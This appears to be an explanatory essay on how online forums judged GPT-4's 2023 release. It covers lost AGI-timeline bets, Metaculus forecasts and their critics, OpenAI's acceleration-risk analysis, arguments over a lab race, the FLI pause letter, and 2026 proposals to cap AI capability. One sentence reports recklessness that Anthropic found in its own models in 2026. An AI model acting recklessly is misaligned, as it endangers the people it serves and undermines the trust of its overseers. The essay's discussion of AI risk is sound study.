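In mid-2022 a Google model did far better than expected on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were simple, and cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Barnett (2022) wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that by December, after seeing ChatGPT, he thought long chains of reasoning were a smaller obstacle than he had believed. He said he had changed his mind more because of his earlier ignorance than because of any new ability. A forecasting model he had built also gave much earlier dates than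 his intuition, and he now thought companies might raise their spending on training faster than he had assumed.

When Barnett conceded, GPT-4 hadn't clearly met even one of the seven conditions. A member claimed it had probably met the MMLU condition, but Barnett doubted that, because GPT-4's average of 86.4% doesn't mean it scored more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects. He paid because he was now very likely to lose and preferred to settle at once. He had also come to think the milestones were bad. About 80% of the MATH problems needed no real mathematical insight, and APPS sometimes accepted programs that were wrong. He still thought only the prediction about the dishwashing robot was fundamentally right.

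One commenter told Barnett to move his timelines to 2025–2029, since he had lost a bet against that forecast. Barnett refused. He said his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years if AGI meant very high scores on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. He expected regulation, war and other setbacks to delay that transformation until long after AI could score that well on exams.

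Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, but they would have lost the 2026 bet anyway. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. A LessWrong member later reviewed the terms and found that AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not the two involving the physical world.

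### What the Metaculus forecasts measured

The website Metaculus combines forecasts from the public into a community prediction. On 24 March, Chris_Leong (2023) posted *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on LessWrong, saying he found the site's latest AGI dates concerning. He asked whether they might be the "fire alarm" for AGI, the clear public signal to act that Yudkowsky had argued would never come. Ben Pace, another member, answered that they obviously weren't, because most governments didn't know Metaculus existed.

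The question about weak AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which it convinces judges that they are talking to a person, at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on the Winograd challenge, which tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
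- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The AGI question is harder to satisfy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists its main requirements: a two-hour Turing test in which the judge tries to expose the machine, enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions, expert knowledge in many fields, and success on hard reasoning tests.

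To see how much GPT-4 itself had moved such forecasts, Hold_my_fish compared six Metaculus questions before and after the launch, reading values off the graphs. Robert_AIZI counted four that had moved to earlier dates. This is very weak evidence of a shift, because six coin flips give at least four heads about a third of the time, and these questions overlapped.

The predicted date had begun its big fall much earlier. Gwern described the graph for the AGI question as an upside-down V, with the date drifting later throughout 2021 and then "drop[ping] over like a stone". He couldn't think of anything important enough in December 2021 to explain the turn, because the famous results came a few months later. A commenter, dsj, thought the data were too noisy to pick out a month, and suggested that forecasters had noticed chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers by having a model write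 out its reasoning. Dsj also thought the graph could be read as a single steep drop in early 2022 followed by little change, which would mean GPT-4 had almost no effect.

Gabe M fitted a straight line to the whole history of the community's predictions. The predicted date of AGI had fallen by 5.5 years per calendar year, and if that continued, it would meet the calendar date on 9 October 2025. The line fitted poorly, since it implies a prediction of about 2040 in March 2023, when the community was predicting about 2033. When Gabe M used only the data from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year, which matches the March figure and puts AGI at 31 October 2023. Both lines have a deeper problem, because forecasters who could foresee that they would soon predict 2025 should have predicted 2025 immediately.

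### The sceptics

On the EA Forum, where Leong (2023) posted the same text, Guy Raveh downvoted it and called these forecasts no more informative than a coin flip. Vasco Grilo checked Metaculus's record using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.254 on AI questions a year before they resolved, which supports Raveh. But there were only 13 such questions, and Metaculus's own weighted forecast scored 0.107 on them. Only one AI question had a record going back three years, so the data were little help in judging forecasts for the 2030s.

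David Mathers worried instead that people were assuming the criteria, which are technical benchmarks that don't matter much by themselves, go together with the things that do matter, such as automating all labour or scientific research. When a member asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI after Microsoft researchers had claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, Erich_Grunewald made a similar point, replying that the forecast was only about those four criteria.

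On LessWrong, Christopher King noticed that the forecasts contradicted one another. Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI, but ordinary AGI about eight years after weak AGI. The mismatch may arise because different people answer each question, but it is still a reason not to rely on any one of the dates.

Titotal made a rival forecast on the EA Forum, predicting that AGI would not arrive for at least ten years and that the AI bubble would shrink once people saw how badly deep learning does without huge datasets. Another member wrote in November 2025 that the forecast still looked good. The ten years run until 2033, so the main prediction is still open, but the reasoning behind it looks worse after 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that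 nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little progress. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

### Where the dates stand in 2026

The Decoder reported the community's medians for 2023 and the year before, and Metaculus showed newer ones at two points in 2026:

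| When | Weak AGI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 2026, earlier reading | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 2026, later reading | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2023 date for weak AGI passed, and both Metaculus questions were still open in the later reading, probably partly because of their criteria. GPT-4's SAT total was 1410 out of 1600, so it must have scored at least 610 in mathematics, above the 600 that the question gives as the 75th percentile. But a developer that trains on much of the web can hardly show that its model saw fewer than ten SAT exams, and few developers have reason to set up the exact Atari test. The AGI date has moved less than a year since 2023, after moving about 26 years in the year before that. King's contradiction also remains, since the later reading puts superintelligence 28 months after weak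 AGI and AGI 38 months after weak AGI.

Forecasts elsewhere vary far more. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"; Lee, 2026) compares the *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, with an expert panel whose median forecast is 2050. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal claim, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

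The gap Barnett described between passing tests and transforming the world is still wide. AI has passed the exams and begun to solve famous open problems, but in October 2026 Todd found no large effect on economic output or employment. Barnett's threshold for transformative AI was a year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant.

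## Did members think the release sped up a race between laboratories?

Some members cared more about whether OpenAI had just brought AGI closer than about when it would arrive. OpenAI had raised this possibility itself in section 2.12 of the system card, which uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and makes powerful AI arrive sooner.

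To study this risk, OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting contests and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and marketing of GPT-4 would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI gave no reason for rejecting the delay. On the quieter launch, it said it had learned from recent experience that quiet publicity achieves little when people can try a striking new ability for themselves.

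OpenAI also studied international stability and concluded that GPT-4's most likely effect abroad was more demand for competing products. It called its forecasting methods experimental. The system card doesn't give the signs the forecasters considered or the size of the effects they predicted, so outsiders can't tell how much waiting six more months would have mattered.

### Had OpenAI already waited?

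Forum members quoted two versions of a sentence in the GPT-4 system card about how long OpenAI had spent on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release. Robert_AIZI, writing the day after the launch, and the main LessWrong thread both quoted "eight months". Zvi quoted "six months", which also appears in later copies of the card. OpenAI evidently changed the number soon after publication, and the footnote numbering shows that it added a note at the same point that some safety work had begun even earlier. Neither number quite fits OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the card that it had been preparing for a safer launch since early August, a little over seven months before 14 March.

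A commenter in the main thread saw a "very obvious gap" between OpenAI's stated worries and its actions. The commenter was unsure why OpenAI had not waited longer, but guessed that after eight months it expected little benefit from waiting another six. Robert_AIZI made the same criticism and wondered whether a neutral observer with no money or prestige at stake would have made the same choice. He left open whether people worried about AI should accept the "half-loaf" of a company that at least says the right things.

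Zvi rewrote section 2.12 as a comic dialogue. In it, the forecasters confirm OpenAI's fears one by one, then suggest delaying the model or not releasing it, and OpenAI answers, "Yeah, sorry. No." He still appreciated that OpenAI had asked the forecasters, and he was right to, since critics knew about the advice only because OpenAI had published it.

Erich_Grunewald objected that the system card doesn't make clear whether OpenAI delayed the release because of the forecasters, or for how long. The card doesn't date their predictions, so OpenAI could have consulted them in the autumn and then waited for part of the time they recommended, or it could have been finishing the product. As the exchange in the main thread showed, a company that released a model after twelve months could write that it had spent them testing and improving it, whatever the reason for the wait.

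The system card suggests that OpenAI spent much of the time finishing the product. To reduce false statements, OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong, which it couldn't have collected before ChatGPT opened on 30 November. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose to about 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. In a later LessWrong discussion of the supposed delay, one member recalled that OpenAI had an RLHF version some months before the launch, but it was significantly worse on most dimensions than the released one. Work like this made GPT-4 both safer and easier to sell, so Grunewald's question may have no clear answer. Any deliberate wait was also shorter than the launch date suggests, because Microsoft had begun giving Bing users access to GPT-4 in February.

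### jimrandomh's case against the release

A member called jimrandomh made the fullest argument that the release was bad for the world, having written it for Hacker News but missed the time when people would have seen it there. The member wanted more comments like it near the top of discussions of big AI announcements, to make taking part in the race less socially rewarding.

jimrandomh argued that AI companies were racing one another to build the most capable systems, while alignment research, the effort to understand and control such systems, was racing against advances in their capabilities. In jimrandomh's view, OpenAI was the main force in the race between companies; it was only slightly ahead, but it was "pushing the hardest for productization". At this pace, jimrandomh expected some future system, though not GPT-4, to improve itself into a superintelligence before anyone was ready.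 By the time such a system was close, too many companies would be racing too closely for humanity to stop, and each would have every incentive to deny the danger.

Jimrandomh granted that more capable models had once been useful for safety. Five years earlier, alignment research had been slow, and people said a major reason was the lack of systems to experiment on. GPT-3 and its successors had filled that gap, and the field was thriving. Jimrandomh thought that if developers could stop there for a few years, researchers would be on track to make AI that was good for everyone, but that as things stood, "humanity probably isn't going to make it."

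Jimrandomh then turned to a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023 that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. Jimrandomh thought the balance had already shifted, but that it would still be much better for OpenAI to slow down at GPT-4 than to continue at the same rate.

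The argument is weakest in its claim about what a few years of research on existing models would achieve, because some failures appear only in more capable systems. For instance, researchers couldn't have used GPT-4 to study the recklessness that Anthropic found in its models in 2026. That doesn't justify going as fast as possible, but a pause at one level of ability would leave some of the research undone.

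### The replies

One member replied that they disagreed "due to differing models of AI risk", without explaining further. The EA Forum post *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* argues from a similar position. It criticizes the movement's focus on scenarios in which AI abilities suddenly take off, and explains why its writer isn't very worried about later GPT models. Someone who holds that view would see a race to build them as mostly ordinary business competition.

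Another member's reply strengthened jimrandomh's case. This member hadn't yet moved to shorter timelines but suspected they might have to. Researchers at Stanford had just retrained Meta's LLaMA model on text generated by GPT-3, and OpenAI had used GPT-4 to grade GPT-4's own answers during training. Competitors can learn from a released model's output even if its maker keeps the design secret.

Some people thought early releases gave society time to react. In ChinaTalk's *GPT-4 AI Unleashed*, Zvi summed up the view of Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the launch, as half of the audience losing their jobs and the other half becoming ten times as productive. Throughout 2022, Labenz had feared that OpenAI didn't understand how powerful its system was. According to a later podcast summary on the EA Forum, he came to suspect it was for the best that OpenAI released GPT-4 when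 it did, because the company's safety work had turned out to be larger and more successful than he could see as a tester.

Under Robert_AIZI's post, Igor Ivanov hoped the advances would get all sorts of people interested in alignment, while memeticimagery expected the money now coming from big technology companies to speed things up. Robert_AIZI observed that rapid progress had also increased interest in slowing down.

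A LessWrong member later objected to giving OpenAI credit for warning people. The member argued that if ChatGPT was going to be invented anyway, the warning would have come anyway, and OpenAI had only used up time that people needed to prepare. Shortly before GPT-4's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander had made the related point that arguments for using up that time now depend on a lot going right later. Companies that race today must become careful when the stakes are higher, and governments must respond sensibly to a crisis. This seems the better argument about timing, because a warning is useful only if people have enough time left to act on it.

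### Was it GPT-4 or ChatGPT?

In Lizka's EA Forum thread, someone asked whether it was just a coincidence that three prominent language models had appeared on the same day. On 14 March, Anthropic had also released Claude, and Google had opened its PaLM model to developers and announced AI writing tools for its office software. One member wondered whether all three companies had chosen Pi Day for the attention, but thought coincidence more likely because there had been so many big releases recently. Another suggested that the companies had coordinated. Anthropic and Google were ready to announce their products that same day, so GPT-4's launch can't have prompted them to build those products. At most, they could have hurried because they expected the launch.

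ChatGPT's release is more likely than GPT-4's to have sped up a race between laboratories. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says that ChatGPT's release probably pushed others to deploy, citing Google's chatbot Bard. Google announced Bard on 6 February, five weeks before GPT-4 came out. Anthropic had trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. In early March, Anthropic said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

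Forum members also blamed ChatGPT. In the comments on Akash's linkpost *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one member wrote that ChatGPT had drawn billions into capabilities research from people who would otherwise never have looked at AI. The member added that Zhu Song-Chun, a Peking University professor, had just told a Chinese political conference that the country must go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. The member concluded that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race".

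Competition also affected OpenAI's own timing. In mid-2023, a LessWrong member guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI three to five months closer, mostly because it had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. Members then argued about how much an early launch matters, which a simple formula can express:

months by which transformative AI arrives sooner = k × months by which the product launches early

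One member thought k was greater than 1, because a launch attracts investment, chips and talent, and these effects compound. Another thought k could be less than 1, because launching a product early isn't the same as developing the technology early. Nobody has measured k, so the six-month delay the forecasters recommended might have gained a year (if k is 2) or only about five weeks (if k is 0.2).

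Separating GPT-4's effect from ChatGPT's would require competitors' internal plans from before and after 14 March, including release dates, training budgets and chip orders. Changes made between ChatGPT's release on 30 November and GPT-4's on 14 March can't be due to GPT-4's launch, though rumours of it may have influenced them.

It also matters where any saved time came from. In a later EA Forum debate about Anthropic's Claude 3, a member pointed out that if a competitor releases its next model three months early, those months must come from pre-training, later training, safety testing or product development. The competitor needs a better model, so it probably won't cut training. That leaves testing and product development, and only cuts to testing would amount to the decline in safety standards that OpenAI described. Without records of where laboratories saved time, the most likely reading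 is that GPT-4 somewhat sped up a race that ChatGPT had already started.

### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after the launch, and published it the following week. A member posted the text on LessWrong as *FLI open letter: Pause giant AI experiments*. It called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter called for research to focus on making existing systems more reliable and easier to understand, and did not ask for a halt to AI development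 in general.

The letter relied on the same Altman essay as jimrandomh, in which OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they use. The letter said that point had come. Its proposal differed from the forecasters' recommendation. They had considered holding back a finished model, while the letter would have left GPT-4 on sale and stopped work on its successors. Stopping that work might have made little difference to OpenAI. Altman said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, although members in the main thread had assumed it was under way. Outsiders would also have struggled to check who was complying, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret.

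The letter called for a six-month pause, which no leading laboratory adopted. Yudkowsky didn't sign it. He wrote in *Time* on 29 March that six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Opponents of a pause developed a different objection in an EA Forum debate that September, arguing that chips and ideas would keep accumulating during a temporary pause, so AI abilities might jump when it ended and leave less time to adapt.

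### What OpenAI proposes now

OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

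This is a joint commitment, whereas jimrandomh wanted OpenAI to slow down regardless of what its competitors did. A company that believes it is in an arms race will see little point in slowing down alone. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that the companies are racing but disputes that it is an arms race, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good for them, even from a selfish point of view. If the winning company's own system might destroy it, each company has some reason to slow down without waiting for a treaty.

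An agreed limit also needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(loss in bits)

One LessWrong member read OpenAI's 2023 graph as showing that GPT-4's loss on the company's own code was just over one bit per word, a perplexity of slightly more than 2. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

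Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text.
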